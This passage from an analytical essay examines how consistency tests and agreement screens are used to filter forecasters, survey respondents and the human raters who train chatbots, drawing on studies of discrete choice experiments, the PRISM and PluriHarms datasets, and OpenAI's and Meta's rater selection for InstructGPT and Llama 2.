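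The company therefore looks for forecasts that are logically consistent but defy common sense. Suppose an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia will invade a European country other than Ukraine and a 7% chance that it will invade Austria. These forecasts obey the laws of probability, but they imply that if Russia does invade such a country, there is an 88% chance that Austria will be among its targets. An AI reviewer searches each agent's forecasts for such oddities and adjusts the forecasts to remove them. The company measures inconsistency by the size of the adjustments.

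Among nine agents that answered the same 1,430 questions, those that needed smaller adjustments were generally more accurate. The rank correlation was 0.85, although with only nine agents the true correlation could be much lower. The adjustments improved the accuracy of all nine agents, and the improvement was statistically significant for four. FutureSearch hopes to use the measure for questions that won't resolve for decades, but the evidence for it comes from questions that resolved within weeks or months.

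This measure also brings back the problem of the answer key. Most people would agree that 7% is too high for Austria, but they would be relying on what they know about Russia and Austria, and the AI reviewer has to rely on similar knowledge. If a human forecaster had an unusual but well-founded view of Russian plans, the same check could count it as an inconsistency, a mistake that can't happen with a test of additivity.

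Gorur, Rago and Toni (2025), in *Argumentatively Coherent Judgmental Forecasting*, used another broad notion of coherence to exclude people. Visitors to a festival in London in June 2024 put forward arguments about three predictions, voted on the arguments, and gave a probability for each prediction. A formula turned each person's votes into a number between 0 and 1, where a number above 0.5 meant that the person's reasons favoured the prediction on balance. The researchers kept people only if their probability was above a certain threshold when their reasons favoured the prediction, or below it when their reasons went against the prediction. They then compared the average forecast of those who remained with a forecast from a betting market or, for the prediction about Nvidia, from the forecasting website Metaculus.

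| Prediction | Outside forecast | All visitors | Those kept, threshold at 50% | Those kept, threshold at the outside forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England wins Euro 2024 | 20% | 38.1% (83 people) | 39.0% (31) | 34.9% (27) |
| Labour wins a majority | 95% | 60.7% (54) | 61.4% (25) | 63.3% (6) |
| Nvidia becomes the most profitable company | 80% | 59.8% (38) | 65.1% (20) | 77.0% (6) |

With the threshold at 50%, the average moved closer to the outside forecast on two questions and further away on the third. With the threshold at the outside forecast, it moved closer on all three, but this is weak evidence because the outside forecast was used both to choose who stayed and to judge how well the screen had worked. That threshold also excluded sensible people by design. A visitor whose reasons favoured Labour and who gave it a 90% chance would have failed for not going above 95%. Only six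 people remained on two of the questions.

The formula is also open to dispute because it gives the same initial weight to every argument that a person votes on. Someone who accepts one argument for a prediction and one against it therefore has to give a probability close to the threshold, even if one seems far stronger.

In a separate online test, Gorur and colleagues showed people the votes and prediction of an imaginary forecaster and asked whether they agreed with the prediction. They analysed answers only from the 46 of 100 participants who passed every attention check. Under the rule, 128 of the predictions were incoherent, but these participants agreed with 76 of them. The researchers concluded that people are not naturally coherent and that forecasting systems need to filter them. The participants may instead have had good reasons to reject the rule. A forecaster who breaks additivity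 loses accuracy whatever the outcome, but one whose probability does not match a count of arguments may have judged some arguments stronger than others.

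## Testing whether a rater's preferences are consistent

Unlike forecasts, preferences can't be right or wrong. A patient can prefer waiting four weeks to paying £20, or the reverse, without being mistaken. A requester who screens people on their preferences can therefore only test whether their answers are consistent, meaning that a single set of tastes could have produced them all.

Much of the experience with such tests comes from discrete choice experiments, surveys in which people repeatedly choose between imaginary options that differ in a few listed features, such as cost and waiting time. Researchers use the choices to estimate how much each feature matters, for example how much people would pay to be seen a week sooner. *The Evolving Landscape of Discrete Choice Experiments in Health Economics* (Nouwens, Marceta and colleagues, 2025) describes these experiments as the most common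 way to quantify the preferences of patients, the public and health-care professionals.

### Dominance, transitivity and repetition

A dominance test offers two options, one of which is at least as good as the other in every respect and better in at least one. For example, a survey might ask people with back pain to choose between two equally distant clinics. Clinic A has a two-week wait and charges £20, while clinic B has a four-week wait and charges £40. Anyone who chooses B fails. The researcher doesn't need to know how much people care about time or money. But as Bliemer, Rose and Chorus (2017) point out in *Detecting dominance in stated choice data*, the researcher does have to assume whether more or less of each feature is better, and if that assumption is wrong, the answer key may be wrong too.

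Transitivity requires that someone who prefers clinic A to clinic B, and B to C, also prefers A to C. If that person picks C over A, no ranking of the three clinics fits all their choices. Three two-way choices can come out in eight ways, two of which are circular, so a person who flips a coin for each choice passes three times in four on average.

The simplest test is to ask the same question again later in the survey. A variant is to change the wording but keep the meaning. For example, the survey might describe an operation once as having a 90% survival rate and once as having a 10% death rate. A respondent who accepts the operation under one description and refuses it under the other fails. The survey should also swap the sides of the options when it repeats a question, because someone who always ticks the left-hand option would otherwise pass.

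People with real preferences sometimes fail these tests too, because their choices vary a little from one occasion to the next. The table shows how often a person would fail one test of each kind if they chose the option they favour with the same probability each time.

| How often the person picks the option they favour | Fails one repeated question | Gives a circular answer to three clinics |
|---|---|---|
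| 90% | 18% | 9% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 19% |
| 50% (no preference) | 50% | 25% |

A person who favours one clinic three times in four has a weak but real preference, and both tests can barely distinguish this person from someone with no preference.

Some researchers have tried to infer from repeated questions why people reverse their answers. *Testing Preference Axioms in Discrete Choice Experiments* (Hougaard, Tjur and Østerdal, 2006) describes a test by Ryan and San Miguel that repeats one choice early in the survey and another later. Ryan and San Miguel took a reversal on both choices as a sign that the person had no settled preferences, on the early choice alone as a sign of learning, and on the late choice alone as a sign of random error or tiredness. Hougaard and colleagues object that one repetition can't separate these explanations. If everyone had the same 20% chance of reversing any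 answer throughout the survey, the test would still classify 4% of people as having no settled preferences, 16% as learners and 16% as tired or error-prone.

Hougaard and colleagues also set out a sounder test of transitivity. The researcher asks each comparison many times, keeps only those in which the person clearly favours one option, and looks for a circle among them. A person has to give the same answer at least six times in a row before the researcher can rule out coin-flipping at the usual 5% level, so testing preferences among three clinics takes at least 18 questions. A less demanding improvement is to add a response such as "comparison meaningless" for people who have no basis for a preference. It differs from "indifferent", which someone may choose after comparing the options carefully.

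### The case against deleting people

In the early 2000s, health economists were deleting answers that failed tests of this kind. Some also deleted answers that looked lexicographic, meaning that the person seemed to decide on one feature alone. Lancsar and Louviere (2006), in *Deleting ‘irrational’ responses from discrete choice experiments*, advised caution because some answers labelled irrational are not. Deleting those removes valid preferences. It can also bias the sample if the people removed have different preferences from the rest, and it leaves fewer answers for estimation.

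They added that the standard statistical model may be able to cope with such answers. The model, called random utility, treats the value of an option as the worth of its listed features plus a random part, which stands for slips, moods and anything that the survey left out. In its usual form, if the better option's features are worth v more than the worse option's, the chance of choosing the worse one is

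P(worse option) = 1 / (1 + eᵛ)

Suppose people's other choices imply that waiting one week less is worth 0.5 and saving £20 is worth 1. Clinic A is two weeks quicker and £20 cheaper than clinic B, so v is 2, and the model predicts that 12% of people will choose B. On this view, choosing B is part of the variation the model already allows for, and those people's other answers are still informative.

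Interviews supplied more direct evidence. Ryan, Watson and Entwistle (2009), in *Rationalising the ‘irrational’*, asked people to think aloud as they completed a health-care choice survey, then compared what they said with the results of the tests. Some people whom the tests classed as irrational gave sensible reasons for their choices. Some had chosen an apparently worse option because they inferred facts that the survey left out, in particular that a more expensive medical test would be of higher quality. For anyone who assumes this, clinic B in the example might well be the better clinic.

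The interviews also gave a reason to keep people who seem to decide on a single feature. Ryan and colleagues found that these people cared so much about one feature that no offered improvement in the others could make up for it, and were not trying to make the task easier. *think aloud a tool for experimental economists* (2009), a post on the health economics blog Healthcare Economist, describes a respondent in the study who came to ignore a feature for a different reason. This respondent, who was unemployed, at first rejected options that cost £48 as unaffordable, but explained that as the questions went on, "the cost was coming out of the equation". The respondent's early and late answers could easily have conflicted, despite close attention throughout. The respondent may have stopped treating the price as real money, which is a fault in the survey as a measure of what people would pay.

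*'Irrational' stated preferences* (San Miguel, Ryan and Amaya-Amaya, 2005) found that most people passed the rationality tests, but that passing depended on demographic characteristics and on how complex the survey was. Many of those who failed seemed to have reinterpreted the task as a slightly different one.

The reasons people give as they choose aren't a perfect record of their actual reasons, since they may make one up to satisfy the interviewer. The interviews also don't show what share of failures in surveys generally have a good explanation. But they do suggest a remedy for cases where respondents infer quality from price, which is to state that both clinics have equally good staff and results. Choosing the slower, more expensive clinic is then much harder to defend.

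### The case for dominance tests

Researchers still have good reasons to include a dominance test. People who answer at random make every estimate less certain, and people who misread the question can bias it. The test adds only one question, and respondents can answer it without making trade-offs. *Assessing Rationality in Discrete Choice Experiments in Health* (Tervonen, Schmidt-Ott and colleagues, 2018) examined 112 health-related choice experiments published in 2015 and found dominance tests in 28. Researchers most often said they used the test to check understanding, followed by attention. They described it as a test of rationality in only three of the 28 experiments.

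Few people failed. Failure rates ranged from 0% to 21% in the 14 studies that supplied figures, and only one study's rate was above 10%. That rate came from a faulty answer key, because the option marked as better did not dominate the other.

Tervonen and colleagues then compared the number of failures with what the random utility model predicted. Failures were less common than predicted in seven cases, about as common in five and more common in two. The model probably overstates how often attentive people fail these questions, because it assumes that choices are equally random throughout the survey. The comparison therefore does not establish that most failures are ordinary variation, with little to screen out. Bliemer and colleagues cite a transport study that allowed the randomness to differ between questions and found that choices were much less random where one option was dominant. A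 person who wavers between a cheap clinic and a quick one will seldom hesitate when one clinic is both. A failure on a clear dominance question is therefore stronger evidence of a problem than the standard formula implies.

Even so, one question is a poor basis for excluding anyone. Suppose 5% of respondents answer at random, and the other 95% pay attention but still pick the dominated clinic 2% of the time. Half of the random answerers fail, which is 2.5% of the sample, and attentive respondents who fail make up another 1.9%. Half of the random answerers therefore pass, and 43% of the people who fail were paying attention.

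*The Sensitivity and Specificity of Repeated and Dominant Choice Tasks* (2022) also found, in four new surveys, that dominance and repeat questions were unreliable screens and used up questions that could have measured preferences. In all but one scenario, they did considerably worse than the root likelihood test, which needs no extra questions. This test fits a statistical model to the survey responses and takes the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the choices a person made. If the probabilities for four choices are 0.8, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.6, the score is 0.74. Someone who picks between two options at random will score close to 0.5.

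The root likelihood test suits people with unusual tastes better than a dominance test does. If the model allows each person's preferences to differ, someone who always picks the more expensive clinic can score well on the root likelihood test but would fail a dominance test. The comparison may somewhat favour the root likelihood test, because the study also used a statistical model to decide which respondents the tests should catch, rather than independent knowledge of who was paying attention.

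Researchers have not settled on what to do with people who fail. In the 2015 review, 46% of the studies with a dominance test excluded people based on the result, sometimes in combination with other tests. In a Danish study of travel time that Bliemer and colleagues describe, researchers discarded all the answers of anyone who failed the one dominance question among nine. *Respondent Understanding in Discrete Choice Experiments*, a review of 75 health studies, found that researchers were also inconsistent in how they reported and used rationality tests.

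In ten of the studies that Tervonen and colleagues examined, researchers checked whether excluding people who failed the test changed the results, and it made no material difference in any of them. This is reassuring about studies that have already excluded people, but it also means there is little reason to exclude them. Tervonen and colleagues warn that people who fail may have more trouble with numbers or health information, so excluding them makes the sample less like the patients whose preferences the study is about. They recommend using the test to check the survey, not to decide which individuals to exclude. If the model predicts many failures even on the clearest possible dominance question, the survey is probably badly designed.

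### Inconsistent scores for chatbot answers

People who rate chatbots see whole answers rather than lists of features, so dominance is harder to define. Most tests of their consistency use repeated or similar items instead. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such items in two public datasets that were not designed for these tests.

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries hold conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the participant scored every answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each score as a number from 1 to 100 but did not show it to the participant. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people each score the same 150 requests to an AI system from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely harmful).

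Ghafouri and colleagues searched for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores were at least 15 points apart. Across the two datasets, more than 5% of raters had inconsistent pairs.

A gap of this size does not always mean the rater is inconsistent. In PRISM, two scores for the same prompt can be for answers from different models, and a rater who gives a good answer 80 and a bad one 40 is doing the job properly. The researchers checked 136 pairs with large gaps and found that only 65 had identical answers, and that the same model had written both answers in only 44 of those 65.

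The 44 pairs are real repeats whose scores differ by 15 to 90 points. They include one person's scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same chatbot greeting, "Hi there! How can I help you today?", in reply to "Hello". The researchers judged that 25 pairs, including those for the greeting, showed no underlying view. In another 14, they thought the rater had made up a view on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it first seemed balanced and then evasive. Four more pairs looked like confusion, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

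These labels are interpretations, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. They labeled every inconsistent score for greetings and other small talk as a missing view, and none for subjective or value-laden content. But they chose the labels partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content, so the pattern follows largely from the method. The greeting's scores could also differ because PRISM participants often scored several answers side by side. Someone who uses the slider to rank answers could give the same greeting a high score next to poor answers and a low one next to better ones. The researchers selected only inconsistent pairs, so we can't tell from the 44 cases how common any of these problems is.

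In PluriHarms nobody rated the same request twice, so the researchers used seven pairs of similar requests. They say that four of these pairs should receive different scores. In one of the four, the first request asks how a school records grades and the second asks for pupils' personal details. Raters scored the second 23 points higher on average. Under the 15-point rule, a rater who made this reasonable distinction could count as inconsistent. Under a stricter definition, 11.6% of 673 cases were inconsistent. This definition counts only gaps of more than 30 points between requests that the researchers considered equivalent, and gaps of more than 15 points in the wrong direction between requests that they considered different.

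The three supposedly equivalent pairs gave quite different results:

| Subject of the two requests | Average harm scores | Raters with a gap above 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding safety controls in a nuclear reactor | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

Almost everyone scored both Goldman Sachs requests near zero, which left little room for a gap. The average scores for the two app requests barely differ, so the large gaps in individual raters' scores must have run in both directions, which looks like wavering. For the reactor, raters on average scored one version 15 points less harmful than the other. The version rated less harmful asked for a plan to maximise power output while suppressing automatic shutdown, and the other asked for steps to override controls while ignoring alarms.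 Some raters may have thought the first sounded more like an engineering problem. One person scored the two versions 0 and 100, which is hard to defend, but counting smaller gaps as inconsistency depends on the researchers' opinion that the requests mean the same thing.

### The 13-point gap in harm ratings

To find out whether inconsistent raters also differ in their opinions, Ghafouri and colleagues used another measure. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as self-harm and privacy, and calculated how widely each person's scores varied within a theme. They then divided this by the variation expected if they had drawn the same number of that person's scores at random:

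**inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within a theme / expected variance of a random set of the rater's scores**

A ratio near 1 means that a person's scores vary as much within a theme as across all requests. The half of raters with lower ratios gave harm scores that were 13.2 points higher on average than the other half's, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and average score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that counting everyone equally gives too much influence to unstable, permissive judgments.

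The gap doesn't show which half is right, because there is no true harm score to check the ratings against. Consistent raters may see dangers that others miss, or they may call things harmful out of habit.

The gap may also come partly from the way that the ratio works. A person who scores everything near 100 has little room to vary. Dividing by the person's own overall variation deals with the simplest version of this problem, because someone whose scores all lie between 90 and 100 has a small number on both the top and the bottom of the fraction. It doesn't solve the problem where a theme is more serious than the rest of the requests. Suppose three people agree exactly about how nine requests compare, but one scores everything 40 points higher than the moderate rater and another 40 points lower, as far as the scale allows:

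| | Five requests in a serious theme | Four other requests | Average score | Inconsistency ratio for the theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe rater | 100, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 40, 60, 80, 90 | 86 | 0 |
| Moderate rater | 60, 70, 80, 90, 100 | 0, 20, 40, 50 | 57 | 0.23 |
| Lenient rater | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 0, 0, 0, 10 | 23 | 0.48 |

The severe rater looks perfectly consistent only because the top of the scale hides the differences between the five requests. In a theme made up of mild requests, the bottom of the scale would make the lenient rater look consistent in the same way. Whether the two effects cancel out depends on the mix of themes, so even after the adjustment, the scale may be causing some or all of the 13-point gap.

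Another difficulty is that requests within a theme should get different scores. Li and colleagues generated versions of the requests that ranged from benign to clearly harmful, and chose them to cover that whole range. Someone who gives every request about self-harm a score of 90 has a ratio near zero for that theme. The ratio may be near 1 if they instead give 15 to a question about avoiding the risks and 95 to a request for instructions, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences. The ratio measures how much a person judges by topic, so someone who reads each request carefully could easily do badly on it.

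Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention can't explain their findings, because the data already excluded people who failed attention checks and the remaining raters could tell clearly harmless requests from clearly harmful ones. This makes random clicking unlikely and strengthens the case for keeping these raters, since requesters want the opinions of attentive people who can recognise harm.

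### What the filter changed

When a requester drops half of the raters, the average rating moves by about 6.6 points, half of the 13.2-point difference between the two halves of the group. Ghafouri and colleagues describe filtering as shifting the average by more than 13 points, but that is the full difference between the halves. A shift of 6.6 points is still large for a filter that is meant to remove noise.

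The finding that filtering reverses the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests comes from simulated panels. To imitate projects that collect only a few ratings per item, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters for each request and took a majority vote, with 50 as the dividing line between harmful and harmless. They compared panels drawn from all raters with panels drawn from each half of the group. The verdict changed for 17 requests when only the more consistent half took part, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did.

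Seventeen out of 150 is 11.3%. The 18.6% seems to combine both filters, since the two counts add up to 28 out of 150, or 18.7%, but the researchers don't state the total behind it. A requester who drops the less consistent half would therefore probably see about 11% of verdicts change on requests like these.

That share would be lower for more typical requests, because nearly two-thirds of the PluriHarms requests came from the middle three of 11 levels of harm, where a small shift in the average can easily reverse a majority. Dropping a random half of the raters would also reverse some of these verdicts. The analysis doesn't include that comparison, so we can't tell how many of the 17 are due to consistency.

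Checking the raters' backgrounds might not reveal the change. Li and colleagues found that men, liberals and people with more education tended to give lower harm scores. But age, sex, education and politics explained almost none of the differences in consistency between raters. A requester could therefore make the panel noticeably stricter by dropping the less consistent half, even if the remaining raters had much the same backgrounds as the original group.

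### Using repeats without a pass mark

For ordinary rating projects, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of the items, with at least 20 others in between so that people don't remember their answers. They estimate that judging one person's consistency takes 15 to 20 repeats, so the person has to rate roughly 200 to 400 items. Many raters do far fewer. Someone who rates 50 items would see about four repeats. Excluding anyone who changes two or more of those four answers would remove 69% of people who answer by flipping a coin, but also 48% of people who favour one option three times in four.

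With so few repeats, a requester can learn more about the items than about the raters. If many raters change their minds about the same item, the item is probably unclear or gives them nothing to judge. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest several changes that address inconsistency without removing any raters. Greetings can be left out, or raters can be asked only whether the reply is acceptable. When an answer could seem either balanced or evasive, raters can be asked about each quality separately. They can also be given an "unsure" option.

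Repeating questions cannot detect raters who understand them differently. A person who always takes "helpful" to mean emotionally supportive will pass every repeat. Interviews can reveal this interpretation, as they did in the health surveys.

It is also unknown whether filtering by consistency produces a better chatbot. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on filtered data, and they call the effect on training an open question. A fair test would have to compare models on new ratings from both the raters the filter kept and those it removed, because a model trained on the stricter half of the raters will be better at predicting that half's opinions.

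## Selecting AI-training raters by agreement with the developer

Raters can pass a consistency test with any opinions they hold steadily. Some AI developers have used a narrower test, in which the research team answers a set of questions and hires people whose answers match its own.

### How OpenAI and Meta chose their raters

In 2022, OpenAI published an unusually full account of its screening for InstructGPT, a version of its language model GPT-3 that it trained with RLHF to follow instructions. According to Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the company hired about 40 contractors through the freelance site Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. It judged candidates on four criteria:

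1. Flagging sensitive text. The researchers marked prompts and responses as sensitive if they could provoke strong negative feelings, for example by being toxic, sexual, violent, judgemental or political. They then measured how often each candidate agreed with them.
2. Ranking responses. Candidates ranked several responses to the same prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared the rankings with their own.
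3. Writing responses. Candidates answered sensitive prompts that called for tact, and the researchers marked the answers from 1 to 7.
4. Self-assessment. Candidates said which topics or cultural groups they felt able to identify sensitive speech about.

The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on flagging and on ranking, and an average mark of 6 for writing. They made the final choice subjectively.

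A strict cutoff of 75% could have excluded some of OpenAI's own staff. In an earlier project on comparing summaries, the company's researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. At that rate, a researcher taking a test of 40 comparisons would match a colleague's answers on at least 75% of them less than half the time. A soft cutoff therefore made sense, although the screening questions may have been clearer than the summaries.

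OpenAI wanted a team that could recognise offensive content about many different groups. It could not legally hire people by demographic group, so it asked candidates about this ability instead. But the flagging test could work against this aim, because a candidate who flagged an insult that the researchers had missed would lose marks.

Meta used a longer screen for Llama 2, a family of language models whose chat versions it also trained with RLHF. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, describe four tests:

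| Test | What candidates did | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Language skills | Timed sections on grammar, reading comprehension and writing style | 90% on the first section and an average of 4 on the other two |
| Meta's guidelines | 42 questions on sensitive topics, ranking answers and writing two answers | 80% agreement with Meta's criteria, and 4 out of 5 for the written answers |
| Meta's quality standards | 31 questions on grading and ranking answers | More than 26 matches with the team's preferences |
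| Writing | Answers to at least 6 of 18 prompts | An average above 4 |

The quality test required at least 27 matches out of 31, or 87%. If misses are random, someone who agrees with the team 90% of the time has an 81% chance of passing, and someone who agrees 80% of the time has a 23% chance.

As with other control questions, adding one question on a disputed point can exclude everyone who holds a particular view. A candidate who rejected one of Meta's policies but agreed with the team on everything else would pass if four of the 31 questions depended on that policy and fail if five did.

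*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what AI developers publish about their training, links these tests to the Meta raters who wrote example answers. Chalkidis could not tell whether the tests also applied to the raters who compared answers, whose preferences trained the reward models.

### Right answers and company policy

Both screens mixed questions that have a defensible right answer with questions about what the company wanted its chatbot to do. Neither paper reproduces the test questions, so some of the items below only illustrate what a ranking test might include.

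| Item | What makes an answer right |
|---|---|
| Choosing the grammatical sentence | The rules of standard English |
| Saying what a passage states | The passage |
| Ranking a true answer above a false one | The facts |
| Saying whether an answer keeps to a two-paragraph limit | The user's instruction |
| Flagging explicit sexual or violent content | Mostly the text, though there are borderline cases |
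| Flagging a remark as judgemental | The researchers' reaction to it |
| Ranking a brief answer against a detailed one | Taste, unless the user asked for a particular length |
| Ranking a refusal against a full answer to a risky request | The company's policy |

A question about policy can have a right answer once the company has stated the policy, but the answer changes when the policy does. During the InstructGPT project, OpenAI told raters to prioritize helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. If a user asked how to pick a lock, and one response explained the method while the other declined, a rater could correctly prefer the explanation under the training rule and the refusal under the evaluation rule.

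Meta told the people who wrote its example answers to put harmlessness above helpfulness when a prompt could lead to a problematic response, so someone who had learned OpenAI's training rule would have had to unlearn it to write for Meta. Disagreeing with the developer on the lock question would show only that the candidate had not applied that developer's rule, but a candidate who prefers an answer containing a factual error has made a mistake under either company's rules.

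A developer could score reading comprehension questions and policy questions separately. A low score on reading comprehension is a good reason to reject a candidate, but a low score on policy may only mean that the candidate hasn't seen the policy, has read an ambiguous rule differently or thinks the rule is wrong.

### What unscreened raters preferred

OpenAI also hired a separate group of raters from the same vendors without giving them the screening test. These "held-out" raters produced none of the training data. The company used them to check whether people who had not helped train InstructGPT also preferred it.

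The unscreened raters agreed with one another 77.3% of the time (±1.3 points), compared with 72.6% (±1.5 points) for the screened raters. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Raters evidently didn't need to be screened to reach this level of agreement. The difference doesn't show that screening lowered agreement, though, because the two groups may have compared different responses. Raters agree more often when comparing a good response with a bad one than when comparing two good ones.

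Unscreened raters also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the screened raters, who chose the largest version of InstructGPT 85% of the time. This is good evidence that the improvement did not just reflect the training team's tastes.

It is much weaker evidence about the effect of the screen. The company selected people partly for their judgments about sensitive text, but only 6.9% of the prompts in the reward model's training data contained sensitive content. If the share was similar in the evaluation, a 30-point difference between the two groups' preference rates on those prompts, with no difference on the others, would change the overall gap by only about two points, less than the three-point margin of error on the 85% figure. The groups could therefore have disagreed substantially about sensitive content without a visible difference in the overall result.

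Some of the unscreened raters would presumably have passed the test too. If 70% would have passed, a 20-point difference between people who pass and people who fail would appear as only a six-point difference between the screened and unscreened groups. A direct test would compare the preferences of accepted and rejected candidates on the same sensitive prompts.

Ouyang and colleagues also divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of raters in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of raters in the remaining group 69.6% of the time. The small drop shows that the models had learned more than the habits of particular individuals. All five groups probably came from the screened team, and if so, the result doesn't show how well the models would predict the preferences of people whom the screen excluded.

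### Agreement without accuracy

*A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2022) provides a more direct test of whether a strict screen produces accurate ratings. To find people who could judge computer-written summaries, the researchers tested 200 Mechanical Turk workers in the United States who had each completed more than 1,000 tasks and had an approval rate of at least 99%.

After training, the workers read three documents, each with one summary, and answered six yes-or-no questions about each summary, such as whether it was grammatical and whether it captured the most important information. The researchers compared these answers with their own. The test also included an instruction to ignore the task and select specific answers.

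Only 26 workers passed. Another 62 failed the attention check, and the remaining 112 passed it but disagreed with the researchers' answers more than once. If all 18 judgments counted, a worker who agreed with the researchers 90% of the time would have had a 45% chance of passing.

The researchers then offered the 26 people about an hour of further work, scoring 40 summaries on how well they captured the important information. Only 12 finished, and the researchers kept all of them whatever scores they gave, so this second step tested willingness to do the work more than skill.

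Workers who passed both steps agreed well with one another. In a new task, they compared summaries with a reference summary and scored how much of the information in each also appeared in the other. Agreement, where 0 is chance, was 0.53 among the eight who finished and 0.08 among 276 workers who hadn't gone through the screen.

But Zhang and colleagues could not show that the selected workers agreed with experts. They compared the median scores from several groups, and from AI models, with the median expert score on a sample of 50 questions:

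| Source of scores | Correlation with experts | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who passed both steps | 0.03 | −0.61 to 0.65 |
| Workers selected by a statistical filter | 0.10 | −0.56 to 0.69 |
| Workers from the recruitment service CloudResearch | 0.08 | −0.58 to 0.67 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.73 | 0.18 to 0.93 |
| ChatGPT | 0.73 | 0.20 to 0.93 |
| GPT-4 | 0.83 | 0.41 to 0.96 |

The intervals for the workers are so wide that their true correlation with experts could be strongly positive or strongly negative, so the study doesn't prove that the selected workers were inaccurate. It does show that high agreement among raters doesn't establish accuracy. The same sample was large enough to find a clear correlation between the AI models' scores and the experts'.

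People can agree because they share a mistake, like the students who all tended to guess prices too low. People who pass a test on one task may also not do well on another, as with forecasters. Raters made yes-or-no judgments about six qualities in the entry test, but gave scores from 1 to 5 on shared information in the later task.

The experts were also an imperfect standard, because they often disagreed with one another. Their agreement on the later task was 0.52, about the same as the selected workers'. In the hour-long task, the highest agreement between any two workers was 0.55, compared with at most 0.27 between any two of three researchers. That comparison favours the workers, because the 12 workers formed 66 pairs and the researchers only three, which gave the workers many more chances of one high score. Even so, a developer whose own team often disagrees has no single expert opinion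 to use as an answer key.

### Hiring people to apply a policy

A developer can reply that it hires raters to apply a policy, not to find out what the public thinks. A product needs consistent rules. If half of the raters reward refusals to a certain kind of request and the other half punish them, the chatbot may refuse one user and help another who asks almost the same thing. A developer can drop a rater who ignores its guidelines, just as an exam board can drop a marker who ignores the marking scheme, even if the marker has good objections to it.

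Ouyang and colleagues come close to this position. They describe their method as a way to align a model with a particular group of people for a particular use, and say they are not claiming that OpenAI's researchers, raters or customers are the right source of preferences. They add that no system could match everyone's preferences at once. On this view, the developer decides whose values the chatbot should follow before hiring raters, and hiring a more varied group would not settle that question.

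The reply justifies testing whether people can apply a rule, but not testing whether they already agree with it. Suppose 30 of 100 candidates think a company's policy is too cautious, but 20 of those 30 can apply it accurately when given it. The company may reject all 30 if it asks for their own opinions, but it needs to reject only 10 of them if it gives them the policy and asks them to apply it.

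Both companies did test candidates on written guidance to some extent. Ouyang and colleagues say that the labelling task used to measure agreement had detailed instructions, and Meta designed its screen partly to test understanding of its guidelines. Disagreement with the developer could still mean that the instructions were unclear or left the decision to the candidate's judgment.

In its instructions for final evaluations, OpenAI explained how to weigh helpfulness against truthfulness and harmlessness, but told raters to settle borderline cases by asking themselves which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Judgments in those cases therefore depended on the raters' own preferences. If OpenAI had chosen raters because their preferences matched those of its researchers, these judgments would tend to reproduce the researchers' tastes.

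A stronger test of rule-following would ask candidates to rank the same responses under two different rules. In the lock-picking example, they might prioritize helpfulness the first time and harmlessness the second. Candidates who change their ranking to fit the rule can apply a policy they don't share, while those who give the same ranking both times might match the company's current policy by luck but would be a poor choice if that policy changed.

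People who dislike a policy may notice problems with it. OpenAI answered raters' questions in a shared chat room and amended instructions that turned out to be confusing or inconsistent. Raters who all agreed with the researchers from the start would probably raise fewer objections.

If raters apply a policy, a company can say that their ratings show how well a chatbot follows that policy, but not how much the public likes it. Meta similarly warns that the content standards used in its safety evaluations probably favoured its own models. It also had GPT-4, which was not subject to Meta's guidance, compare the chatbots. GPT-4's judgments reflect its own training, so this second comparison was not neutral.

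### What developers disclose now

Outsiders can discuss these problems for InstructGPT and Llama 2 because the companies described their screens. Chalkidis found much less information about newer models after examining documents for six model families from five companies. The survey, last updated in September 2025, reports the following about the selection of raters:

| Model family | Early disclosure | Later disclosure |
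|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | Four screening criteria for InstructGPT in 2022 | Nothing further for GPT-4 or later models, including GPT-5 |
| Anthropic's Claude | Recruitment methods and demographics in 2022, with no filtering by agreement | Types of work and use of outside platforms, but no selection criteria |
| Google's Gemini | Attention to diversity in some projects, but no screening details | No selection criteria |
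| Google's Gemma | Nothing | Nothing |
| Meta's Llama | Four tests for Llama 2 in 2023 | Nothing for Llama 3 or Llama 4 |
| Alibaba's Qwen | Nothing | Nothing, though the company described its labelling rules for Qwen 2.5 |

In 2022 Anthropic collected preferences without screening raters for agreement with its staff or by any other direct measure of quality. It recruited experienced workers on Mechanical Turk and concentrated on those who completed the most work, which may have favoured people who worked quickly. It mostly let raters decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, hoping for varied data and the wisdom of the crowd. It also trained its reward model without the comparisons in which raters had expressed only the weakest preference, so people who rarely felt strongly had less influence on the model.

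Chalkidis suggests several reasons for the decline in disclosure. Developers may want to protect trade secrets, or may have little new to say about their methods. Their recent reports focus on new abilities and test results. Developers also rely more on training data written or judged by AI models. The most recent OpenAI and Anthropic documents in the survey don't explain how the companies use human preferences, if they still do.

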